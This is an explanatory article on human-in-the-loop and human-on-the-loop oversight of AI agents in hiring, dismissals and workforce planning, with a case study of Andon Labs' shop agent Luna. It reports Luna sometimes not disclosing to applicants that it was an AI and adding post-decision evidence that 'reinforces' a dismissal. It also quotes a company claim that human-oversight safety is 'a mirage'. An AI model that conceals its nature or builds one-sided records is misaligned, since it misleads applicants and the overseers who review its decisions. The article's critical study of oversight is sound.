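# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI agents in hiring, firing and workforce planning

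## What do "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean?

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight are two ways for an organisation to keep a person in charge of software that can act by itself. With a human in the loop, the AI's proposed decision takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the AI's decisions take effect without approval, but a person monitors them and can stop or reverse them. An employer can also leave the human out of the loop, so that decisions take effect and nobody has the job of intervening. Employers now face this choice in hiring, dismissals and workforce planning because AI agents have begun to do parts of all three.

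An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through software, for example by sending an email or changing a record. A scoring tool is simpler: it takes in a CV, returns a number, such as 62 out of 100, and stops. An agent given the same CV and told to fill the vacancy might compare the CV with the job advert, look up the applicant's earlier applications, offer the last interview slot to somebody else, and write and send a rejection. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, describe this as a move from systems that respond to systems that act. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A scoring tool only makes a prediction, or at most a recommendation, while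 an agent can carry out all four steps without pausing.

As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, people overseeing older systems checked whether a single output, such as a risk score, was correct. An agent takes a series of steps, and some of them may have made expensive or irreversible changes before anyone reviews the last one. A scoring tool also needs a person to act on its scores, unless the employer adds a rule that automatically rejects everyone below 50. An agent can act on its own, so the employer has to deliberately include a person in the process.

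### Does the action wait for a person?

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two terms by whether a decision would still be made without the person. A person is in the loop if no decision would be made without them, so the action has to wait for them. A person is on the loop if the decision would be made anyway, but they could have prevented or changed it. This causal test is more useful for sorting real cases than the image of a loop, which is not much help.

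A manager who clicks "approve" two hundred times a morning without reading anything is in the loop because each decision needs the manager's approval, though that approval may provide little oversight. A manager who can veto a decision before it goes out automatically is on the loop, even with 24 hours to do so, because the decision proceeds if the manager does nothing.

The type of oversight can also change from one decision to the next within the same system. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and in an emergency brakes too fast for anyone to intervene. In hiring software, a recruiter may approve every rejection email but not the ranking that put some CVs on her first screen and others on her fortieth.

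### Where the terms come from

The idea began in engineering, where "supervisory control" means that a machine runs by itself for short stretches while a person watches from a distance and occasionally steps in. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined such arrangements for remote-controlled underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They proposed a scale of increasing machine authority, which engineers now call levels of automation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular belief that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but its inventors had never intended it to.

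Levels 5 and 6 of the scale matter most here. In a version from 2000, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and acts unless the human does so. This is one more step on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that it changes the person's role in kind, from gate to switch, and the line between in the loop and on the loop falls there.

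The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described a growing class of supervisory jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

The three-way vocabulary of in, on and out has a long history in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on such weapons, sorted robotic weapons by the amount of human involvement:

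- in the loop: the robot selects targets and uses force only on a human command;
- on the loop: the robot does both under an operator who can override it;
- out of the loop: the robot does both with no human input at all.

Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a person on the loop, if the supervision was so limited that the person made no practical difference. This qualification applies well beyond weapons. Human Rights Watch also cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but warned that an override would be useless if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Although they disagreed about the weapons, neither considered a person's formal position strong evidence of human control.

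Machine-learning researchers often use "human-in-the-loop" in another sense. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that the term often refers to interactive training. In active learning, for example, the model selects the examples it is least certain about for a person to label. That person helps train the model but has no say in what happens to any particular applicant. Mitchell and colleagues think that AI agents have now combined roles from several traditions, leaving one overworked user to prevent accidents (from aviation), authorise serious actions (from weapons) and supply feedback that may be used in further training.

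*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) gives useful general definitions. A person in the loop influences every decision cycle of the system. A person on the loop monitors the system as a supervisor and intervenes only when needed. When people are out of the loop, the system works alone. The paper describes this as appropriate where people lack the knowledge or reaction time to respond well, as with collision avoidance in cars.

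Each arrangement has drawbacks. Requiring a person at every step creates bottlenecks, and that person may not have enough information to do anything useful. A supervisor has to keep track of what the system is doing, and performs badly when they trust it too much or too little. People who are out of the loop lose the skills they need to take over when something fails.

"Influences every decision cycle" is a looser definition than Baum and Laux's gate. A colleague whose comments feed into every hiring decision, but whose absence would not delay any of them, is in the loop under the first definition but not under Baum and Laux's.

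Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. One, speaking about the energy industry, talked of releasing the human gradually.

### One phrase, several meanings

Some authors use "human in the loop" for opposite things. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) reserve the phrase for systems that the AI drives. Their example is a video recommender that takes people's corrections into account but chooses what to show. Their contrasting example, which they call "AI in the loop", is a physician who prescribes steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury and receives a warning from an AI system. The physician may change the prescription or keep it, and could have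 treated the patient without the AI.

They care about the name because the right way to evaluate a system depends on who controls it. If the AI is in control, its accuracy is a fair measure of the whole system. If a person is in control, accuracy is not enough, and the evaluation should measure whether the person's decisions and their results improve. Cheng and Cheng apply the distinction to agents and observe that authority shifts towards the agent as it gains the ability to execute actions, leaving people to handle the exceptions.

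The two vocabularies can label the same hiring system differently. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023 an algorithm has first shown them a list of recommended candidates. Recruiters may ignore the list and are responsible for the final choice of whom to contact. Kaya and Bogers call this a good example of human-in-the-loop, following Methnani and colleagues' definition, but in Natarajan and colleagues' vocabulary it would be AI in the loop. The two vocabularies compare as follows for three common set-ups.

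| Set-up | Natarajan and colleagues | Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter picks candidates with the help of an AI ranking | AI in the loop | Human in the loop |
| An agent drafts rejections and holds each one until a recruiter approves it | Human in the loop | Human in the loop |
| An agent sends rejections while a recruiter watches and can stop it | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |

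A vendor who advertises "a human in the loop" could therefore mean any of these. Asking what happens if the recruiter does nothing all day helps tell them apart. No applicant hears anything with the ranking or the held drafts, but the rejections still go out with the agent that sends by itself.

The term "human oversight" can also be confusing. Baum and Laux classify human oversight, as the European Union's AI Act uses the phrase, as an on-the-loop role because an overseer stands outside a process and corrects it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the same view. On this view, a person who must approve every decision is part of the process, and approving decisions does not in itself make them an overseer. The same person can hold both roles, though Baum and Laux warn that running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it. The legal requirements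 for that person are a separate matter and differ between statutes.

### Who decides, when, and can anyone undo it?

Discussions of loops often confuse three questions: who decides, when the person acts, and whether anyone can undo the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly argues that "human in the loop" is not a yes-or-no safeguard. The person might approve a plan, confirm a single transaction, watch a stream of activity or investigate after an incident, and sees different information in each role.

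A recruiter can have the power to reject an AI's recommendation and never really use it, so an organisation chart may not show who decides. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Rubber-stamping means approving an AI's output without examining the case. The two can occur separately. For example, a recruiter with automation bias may read the whole file, and so not be rubber-stamping, but still defer to the AI's score.

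Baum and Laux distinguish people on the loop by whether they act live, afterwards or in advance. A manager watching a dashboard can stop a particular decision. One who reads the log every Friday can only change how the system treats next week's applicants. One who sets limits beforehand, for instance by barring the agent from rejecting anybody with an internal referral, affects every decision without seeing any of them. A review a day after the decision still counts as live if the decision has not yet taken effect.

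Whether an action can be undone doesn't depend on whether a person is in or on the loop. A one-way action cannot be undone, or can be undone only with serious harm to the person affected. Moving an interview from Tuesday to Wednesday is normally easy to reverse, but dismissing someone is not, even if the employer later offers the job back. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the exchange as notification rather than control if an agent has already taken an irreversible step before it asks. A recruiter may then receive a message headed "please review" with nothing left to decide.

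### One rejection email, three arrangements

Suppose a hospital advertises for a payroll clerk with three years' experience. One applicant has it, but her CV lists two of those years under "finance assistant", and only her covering letter explains that the job was mostly payroll. The agent counts only one year and writes a rejection.

With a recruiter **in the loop**, the agent's rejection emails are held as drafts until she approves them. On Tuesday morning she opens the queue and sees the email, the agent's stated reason ("one year of relevant experience") and, if the hospital has set up the software sensibly, the applicant's CV and letter. She can refuse the draft, correct the count, ask the applicant a question or move the applicant to the interview list, and the applicant will never know that a rejection was drafted. The applicant has to wait until the recruiter reaches her case. If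 the recruiter approves the whole queue without opening the letter, the mistaken rejection is still sent, with a person's approval on record.

When the recruiter is **on the loop**, the agent sends the email overnight. On Tuesday morning she sees a dashboard reporting 212 rejections, with a short reason for each. She has to notice that one of them is wrong, though nothing requires her to open it. If the hospital delays sending, she may still have time to cancel the email. Once it has gone out, she can only correct the record, write to apologise and offer an interview.

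**Out of the loop.** The agent sends the same email, and nobody is assigned to check it. The applicant is the first person who could spot the error, but she may not know what the agent counted. If she writes back and someone reads her message, the hospital might reopen her case. If she does not write back, an audit of the agent's instructions could at most change them for the next vacancy.

The hospital can discard an unsent draft rejection in a few seconds. A sent rejection may be harder to reverse, because by the time the recruiter finds the mistake on Friday, the applicant may have accepted another job, perhaps a worse one, and the hospital may have promised the post to someone else.

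## Where in a hiring process does AI already decide?

The hospital's rejection email came early in hiring, where employers most often let software decide alone. AI also does a lot of the later work, including whole interviews, but a person usually still chooses whom to hire. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, mapped the AI features of well-known hiring products onto five stages: designing the job, sourcing, screening, interviewing and making the offer. They found AI features at every stage except the offer.

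### Advertising and sourcing

Employers decide what a job requires before advertising it, and recruiters now often ask a chatbot to draft the job description, the interview questions and the rubric (the criteria for scoring candidates). Amazon Connect Talent, a hiring product released in preview in April 2026, generates the questions and scoring criteria from an existing job description. Amazon says recruiters approve both before the software contacts any candidates, so a human is in the loop.

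That one approval covers every applicant, so any mistake in the plan affects all of them. A recruitment director told Surati and colleagues that his team had used an AI-written rubric without noticing that its seventh item did not belong there.

Sourcing means looking for suitable people who have not applied. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, which became available to all customers of its recruiting software in September 2025, turns a job description and the recruiter's notes into a list of qualifications. It then matches the list to LinkedIn profiles and helps write messages to the people it finds, according to ERE Weekly, a recruitment newsletter. HR Brew's *LinkedIn's first agent, Hiring Assistant, expands availability globally after first year* (2025) reports that the assistant can also handle some basic screening questions while the recruiter is away.

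The staffing company TalentBridge uses an AI recruiter called Caroline for outreach, scheduling and initial screening. In *When AI should—and shouldn't—handle hiring* (Mills, 2026), its chief executive says that final conclusions should remain with human recruiters. People whom the search misses never reach that stage, and they receive no rejection because they never applied.

### Screening and ranking

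The best independent evidence on screening comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. These employers tended to use automated tools early, before any direct human contact, and mainly for jobs that attract many applicants or for graduates with short CVs. One company in the *Key findings* chapter receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles, and gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements.

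The simplest tools screen applicants with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether they have the right to work in the UK. A "no" ends the application without anyone looking at it. The ICO does not count this as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the applicant. Other tools evaluate applicants by scoring CVs, written answers, psychometric games and interview transcripts, and some predict an applicant's personality from their language and tone in a video interview.

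Employers generally told the regulator that hiring managers reviewed these scores and manually chose which candidates advanced. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

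The ICO calls rejections of applicants rated red rubber-stamping and treats them as fully automated decisions. Two applicants for the same job can therefore get different kinds of decision, one made by a manager who read their answers and the other made automatically from a colour rating.

Most of the employers who spoke to the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) thought their tools only supported hiring decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that in practice the tools were making those decisions. These employers volunteered, so they may well be more careful than others. The ICO did not audit them or study what happened to applicants. On 31 March 2026, in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO asked businesses generally to review their use of such tools.

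### Interviews and shortlists

Connect Talent also conducts the interview. Candidates can speak to an AI agent at any hour, typically for 10 to 20 minutes according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs*. The agent adapts its questions to the answers and then scores the interview. The recruiter receives the scores, notes and a full transcript. The Indian Express' *Amazon unveils AI tools to automate hiring and supply chain decisions* reports that the interviewing and note-taking involve no human intervention. An Amazon vice president told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the software hands the candidate over to a human recruiter only after these steps.

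In the process Amazon describes, nobody supervises the interview, but a recruiter decides what to do with the result. How much the recruiter decides depends on what happens to candidates with low scores, and product descriptions are not enough to establish that. A recruiter with 200 interviews of 15 minutes each would need 50 hours to listen to them all, so recruiters will probably use the scores to choose which transcripts to open.

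Amazon also removes names and identifying details from the recruiter's dashboard, which displays scores and performance data instead of CVs. This should make it harder to favour candidates by sex or ethnicity, but it also leaves the recruiter with less information to check a score against. The payroll clerk's two years as a "finance assistant" would be noticed only if she explained them to the interviewing agent.

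Amazon entered this market late. Hirevue (2026), an established seller of interview software, launched its own voice-based AI Interviewer in June. According to TechTarget's *Amazon Connect Talent*, McDonald's uses chatbots from Paradox and Starbucks uses one from Sapia.ai. In the same piece, the analyst Josh Bersin wondered whether such a crowded market was worth Amazon's time.

In a survey by Greenhouse, another hiring-software company, 63% of job seekers said they had faced an AI interview. According to Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, Greenhouse's head of HR said 70% had not been told AI was involved. Amazon says candidates using its product will know they are dealing with AI.

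### Offers and rejections

TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* notes that generative AI tools can write both offer letters and rejection letters. Employers have different reasons to check each kind. An employer makes perhaps one offer per vacancy, and if it makes a mistake, it will pay a salary to the wrong person. It may send hundreds of rejections, and a mistaken one mostly harms an applicant the employer will never hear from again. The ICO found that efficiency and human involvement conflicted most noticeably when employers rejected people.

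### Six hundred applicants, one hire

An article in Chief Talent Officer, a magazine for HR executives, gives the example of a vacancy that attracts 600 applicants. An AI tool ranks them all and drops 450 that it rates as poor fits. The hiring manager reviews only the remaining 150, invites eight to an interview and hires one.

The tool alone rejected 450 of the 600 applicants, or three quarters, and the manager turned down another 149. Most employers would still describe this process as human-led, since a person made the final choice.

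Baum and Laux's test classifies the oversight of the two groups differently. No one gets an interview or an offer unless the manager acts, so a human is in the loop for the 150. The 450 stay out even if the manager does nothing. A human is on the loop for them, at least in principle, if the manager can search the removed applications and restore one, but not if the software hides them altogether.

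The manager also has no way to learn from the tool's mistakes. If the tool wrongly removed one in fifty of the 450, nine suitable people would be lost, more than the manager interviewed, and none of them would appear in any queue. The article suggests that the errors might follow a pattern, such as consistently misreading military experience or a CV gap from caring for a relative.

### From summary to automatic rejection

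The same article proposes a four-step scale for how much influence an employer gives AI over a decision:

- **Assist:** the AI helps a person do the work, for example by summarising interview notes.
- **Inform:** it supplies analysis for a person to weigh, such as labour-market data for a role.
- **Recommend:** it proposes an action or a ranking, such as a shortlist.
- **Determine:** its output takes effect unless someone steps in, as with an automatic rejection.

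An employer is supposed to set a maximum level of AI influence for each decision, which the author calls an "AI influence ceiling". The ceiling depends more on the decision than on the user's job or skill. An HR adviser might give AI wide freedom to draft a list of frequently asked questions but very little in a dismissal review.

This framework comes from one practitioner, who tried it out on scenarios from HR, education, research, finance and operations but describes it as a management framework, not a validated instrument. It is also coarser than the loop vocabulary at the top end, because "determine" covers rejections whether or not anyone is monitoring them.

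The scale is most useful for showing how an employer can reach the top level without meaning to. A screening tool starts by summarising CVs, then ranks them. There are too many for recruiters to review, so someone sets a cutoff and recruiters see only the top quarter. Later, someone connects the cutoff to automatic rejection emails. Each change looks like a small efficiency in the settings menu, and nobody ever approves the move from informing recruiters to deciding who is rejected.

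The cutoff matters most to the recruiter because it removes applicants she could still have reached by scrolling down a ranked list, such as number 400. For the applicant, the rejection emails matter most, since the employer can easily lower the cutoff and bring people back before the emails go out.

How often this happens is unclear. The article calls the drift common and cites a 2022 survey in which 64% of HR professionals said their AI or automation tools automatically filtered out unqualified applicants. That figure is old, and a one-time survey cannot show whether those employers drifted into filtering or chose it. How much authority an employer gives a screening tool is also an issue in the lawsuit against the software company Workday.

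### How much control do recruiters feel they have?

Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025, for about an hour each over Zoom, and asked them to reconstruct a recent hire. All had used generative AI in hiring, and 15 used ChatGPT. The researchers found 19 of the participants by sending 560 messages on LinkedIn, and the other three through acquaintances and referrals.

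Most of the recruiters felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" said one. But some described doing little to check the AI's output. A senior recruiter had an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants by itself, and she sent them to interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to. Another recruiter did not double-check which applicants her filter removed. A third gave the hiring manager AI summaries of his interviews and said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

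Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" of hiring because it writes the criteria and summarises the evidence, so a recruiter can make every choice personally and still depend on what the AI included. This influence is easy to overlook because it falls mostly under "assist" and "inform", the two lowest steps of the scale, and an employer could ban automatic rejections without reducing it.

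Recruiters did not always choose to use AI. One said their company had a goal for every department to use it to be more productive. Participants disagreed about how much it helped, with one saying it saved 60% of the day and another seeing no leap in anybody's placements. A recruiter with one year's experience worried that she would become unable to do her job without ChatGPT, which would also make it hard for her to overrule it. Some participants objected to particular uses. One did not trust AI to screen candidates at all, and another wanted no AI in interviews.

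The study was small and limited to the US, and its participants had all replied to a message about AI. Three of them withheld details because of company policy. The researchers relied on what recruiters remembered and did not observe them at work, so they cannot say how often an AI summary changed who got a job. The study is better evidence that recruiters can feel in control while checking very little.

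### How many employers let AI reject applicants?

The share of employers that use AI in hiring is uncertain. SHRM, the US professional body for HR staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. More than half had no AI in HR and no plans to adopt any during 2026. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM gives its sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. It also sells AI training, though it has less at stake than a software vendor.

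Vendors report much more use of AI. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) puts it at 77% of HR teams, and Resume Genius, which sells CV-writing software, puts it at 87% of hiring managers in *AI Impact on Hiring 2026* (2026).

Figures on rejection are less reliable, because companies with a commercial interest ran most of the surveys. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* also comes from a seller of CV software, and such firms benefit when applicants fear automated screening. Resume Genius asked about rejection in its *Hiring Insights Report*, and *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the method. HR Dive covered a 2025 poll by the careers site Resume.org, and the ICO cites one by Zinc, a background-checking company.

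| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| MyPerfectResume, 2026 | 1,000 US HR employees | 65%: AI rejects applicants before a person sees them |
| Zinc, cited by the ICO | 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals | 37%: they automate rejections entirely |
| Resume.org, reported by HR Dive, 2025 | Nearly 1,400 full-time workers; shares are of companies using AI | 35%: rejects on AI recommendations at any stage; 39%: only at the initial stages |
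| Resume Genius, 2026 | 1,000 US hiring managers | 6%: AI advances or rejects people with limited human review; 19%: AI screens some out by human-set rules |

The Resume.org figures do not show whether a person checked the recommendation first. The widest gap, between 65% and 6%, is harder to explain, since each company surveyed 1,000 people in the US through the polling firm Pollfish at about the same time. Adding Resume Genius's 19% to the 6% gives only 25%.

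The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. MyPerfectResume asked what share of applicants AI rejects automatically, and a respondent whose software asks a single kill question could reasonably give a number. Resume Genius seems to have asked respondents to pick the one description that fitted best, because the shares for its four answers add up to exactly the 79% who use AI. The largest share, 32%, said that AI recommends or ranks candidates but humans make all final hiring decisions. The employer with 600 applicants could truthfully have chosen that answer and also told MyPerfectResume that AI rejects more than half of its applicants before anyone sees them.

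## What happens when an AI agent manages staff and makes plans?

Employers that use AI to screen applicants usually leave the final hiring decision and the management of staff to a person. Andon Labs, an AI research start-up in San Francisco, gave nearly all of this work to an agent called Luna. The company rented a shop, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to open a store and make a profit. On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss a worker. The company said it knew of no earlier case of an AI boss firing a human. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, a TIME exclusive published the same day, called the case an early glimpse of what having an AI boss could look like.

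People at Andon Labs prompted that decision, reviewed it and carried it out, so the case is weaker evidence of an AI firing someone than the headlines suggest. It is better evidence of how a person and an agent can dismiss someone together.

Andon Labs published long extracts from Luna's logs, which makes the case unusually easy to follow. The company also benefits from the attention. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. The company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, promises organisations that run without humans in the loop and calls the safety such humans provide "a mirage".

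### How Luna ran the shop

Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna, the store's AI manager, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Luna works through email, a phone line, a company card and security cameras.

Luna also hired the staff. It advertised on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked.

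Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees everyone's pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, followed by the words "For now."

After that, Luna managed people without asking for approval first. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists changes to the staff schedule among the decisions that no human had approved beforehand. An AI's account of its own independence is weak evidence, but the mistakes that others describe are consistent with the post. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee asking for someone to come in.

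Luna and Mona, a second Andon agent that runs a café in Stockholm, approved all 26 requests for time off, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a secondary source on Andon's research, reports that seven of these requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the store closed. Luna also let an employee who was saving for a car work every day in May, probably in breach of California's labour law.

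SUCCESS reports that Luna paid its female employees $2 an hour less than the man it hired. With only two or three staff, nobody can tell from the pay gap alone whether sex was a factor, but most employers would want a person to look into it before the first payday.

Lukas Petersson, Andon's chief executive, said the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, according to The Next Web. That puts a human on the loop for everyday management. Stepping in depends on someone noticing the decision, which gets harder as the number of agents grows. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), on its earlier vending machines, explained that the company could check almost every customer interaction by hand because the network was still small.

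### Seventeen late arrivals

When someone asked Luna whether the shop had any basic workplace rules, it wrote an employee handbook. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that under the attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after a warning could mean fewer hours or dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory. A language model works from the text supplied to it at the time, so a document from weeks earlier has no effect unless the software or a person retrieves it.

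One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and had been late at least three times by the end of the ninth. One Sunday, while working alone, the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. When the worker messaged promising to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem and that the first hour was always quiet, but the worker clocked in at 11:08. Replies like Luna's may have made the lateness "excused" under its own policy.

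Eventually people at Andon told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and recommended a documented verbal warning, which is milder than the written warning in the policy. It argued against dismissal because there was "no prior formal step on file", and offered to go further if the humans saw a reason to.

A manager at Andon answered that several formal conversations with the worker had already taken place offline. According to Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian account that draws on the published logs, the manager then mentioned the worker's constant lateness, said something seemed to go wrong on every shift, and asked Luna to consider whether the shop was really the right place for this person. Petersson conceded that this was a leading question.

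Luna then reviewed the whole history and listed the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. The people at Andon chose dismissal. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised that it was best to give the news in a conversation, so a human did.

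After the approval, Luna logged that the worker had left the shop open and empty during a shift, and called this a serious performance issue that "reinforces the separation already greenlit". The incident was worth recording, but anyone who later reviews the dismissal has to separate the evidence behind the decision from evidence that Luna added after Andon had made it.

### Which model, and which warnings?

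Reports disagree about which model was behind Luna. The Next Web names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon's own announcement, which NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces, names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model running "at the time", and Mint agrees. Andon knows which model it was running, so Opus 4.8 is almost certainly right. An earlier model may have run the shop before that, which would explain the confusion.

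The disagreement about warnings matters more. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* say Luna gave the worker months of escalating warnings and extra training, and Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, also reports repeated warnings. But in the logs, Luna excused the lateness and found no formal step on file. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that an Andon staff member told Luna about previous warnings.

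The most likely explanation is that people at Andon had warned the worker in conversations that Luna had no record of. If so, the worker did get a warning, though not from Luna, and Luna could not independently check the statement that removed its main objection to dismissal.

### Who made the decision?

Baum and Laux's test, which asks whether a decision would have gone ahead without the person, sorts the steps like this.

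| Step | What people at Andon did | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the first staff | Could step in | On the loop |
| Setting schedules, pay and time off | Could step in | On the loop |
| Excusing the lateness | Stepped in after weeks | On the loop |
| Recommending dismissal | Told Luna to find the policy, supplied facts, questioned its first answer | In the loop |
| Dismissing the worker | Reviewed, approved and delivered it | In the loop |

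Andon's staff may not have been "on the loop" when Luna turned down applicants by phone. If none of them listened to the calls, they were in practice out of the loop.

The row about the recommendation differs from the usual approval gate, in which software proposes something and a person checks it. Here a person raised the problem, Luna proposed a warning, the person gave Luna reasons to reconsider, and people at the same company then approved the new answer. Because someone at the company had steered Luna toward reconsidering, the company was poorly placed to give an independent second opinion on the result.

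The effect of the questions is hard to measure. Finding the handbook was enough to get a verbal warning. Dismissal followed only after Luna had received both the information about earlier talks and the hint about the worker's suitability, so the published logs don't show how much each contributed. The information alone might have been enough, because it answered the reason Luna had given.

The dismissal may still have been justified. Petersson argued that a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier, and Felix Carson, who works at the shop, told reporters that this was probably true. An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires also called the worker unreliable. The worker did not answer a request for comment, so almost everything known about the case comes from the employer and its staff.

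The risk is that a manager who wants to fire someone could keep questioning an agent until it recommends dismissal, and then present the recommendation as impartial. Only the full conversation would reveal this, because the final recommendation reads the same however the manager obtained it.

### Would another model have done the same?

Andon replayed the case with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. After an X user guessed that the older GPT-4o would not fire the worker, Andon tested that model too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports Andon's interpretation that the most advanced models would have agreed with Luna and weaker ones would have hesitated.

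Three runs per model is very few, and Andon's claim in its announcement that "most models would have done the same" rests on four out of seven models. The replays also start from a case that people had already noticed and put together, whereas Luna had the worker's clock-in times for weeks and did nothing with them. Andon could test how much the manager's hint mattered by giving the models the same record with a neutral question, such as what the shop should do next, and comparing the answers.

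In the search for a replacement, however, Luna recommended an applicant whose history raised several concerns, including frequent job changes, which it interpreted as broad experience. The models also recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 replays. When Andon reminded them of the dismissed worker's behaviour, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21. Luna failed to reach any of the applicant's referees but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, as the models did in 17 of 21 replays.

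Andon then required at least one referee to confirm the applicant's record before any hire. None did, and the applicant did not get the job. This intervention was firmer than the one in the dismissal. It was also fairer, because an employer can apply a stated condition to every applicant and an outsider can check whether it did. A hint in a chat affects one person and is much harder to trace.

### Approving a plan and approving an action

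Luna's attendance policy was a plan in that it set out in advance what would happen to people. Workforce planning consists of such decisions about how many people to employ, how much to spend on them, who works which shift and, in a layoff, whose jobs to cut. Some managers already ask chatbots for help with individual cases. Fortune (2025) reported that managers were asking AI whether to fire someone, when few companies had given their staff coherent training or guidelines.

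A plan is reversible until somebody carries it out. If an employer deletes a spreadsheet that lists 40 jobs to cut, all 40 people still have their jobs. The plan becomes harder to reverse with each step, as managers tell the staff, end contracts and hand over the work. Some of these steps cannot be undone. For example, the employer may be unable to rehire a good employee who has already signed with a competitor.

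When people carried out plans themselves, they had time to notice mistakes before the plans took effect. An AI agent can write a rota and publish it, or list jobs to cut and then draft and send the layoff letters. The law sometimes forces a delay, as California's rules on notice of mass layoffs do, but most changes to budgets and shifts have no such delay.

Approving a plan therefore differs from approving the actions under it. A manager who approves a plan agrees to a rule or a total, while one who approves an action decides what happens to a particular worker, with that worker's file open. Suppose Luna had remembered its handbook and applied it by itself. It could have issued a written warning after a worker's third late arrival and dismissed the worker some weeks later, and the only human decision would have been to accept the handbook. The person who accepted it might have been thinking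 of careless staff and never considered an employee who was late because a bus route had changed.

Agents can also change rules later. SUCCESS reports that Luna updated the handbook after reviewing camera footage of an employee checking a phone during a slow hour. That one incident led to a rule for all staff, which an earlier approval of the handbook would not have covered.

An older case shows what happens when no step after the plan requires human approval. The Conversation describes a worker named Diallo who lost his job because a previous manager had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. Linked systems then acted on the missing entry one after another. His managers could not explain what was happening or overrule it.

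According to the article, the absence of AI was to blame, since a system with some knowledge of personnel matters might have recognised the mistake. That may be right, and a current agent could well have asked whether the contract had lapsed by accident. But the managers' problem was that nobody had given them a way to stop the sequence, and a more intelligent system would not necessarily include one.

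### What the person approving a plan cannot see

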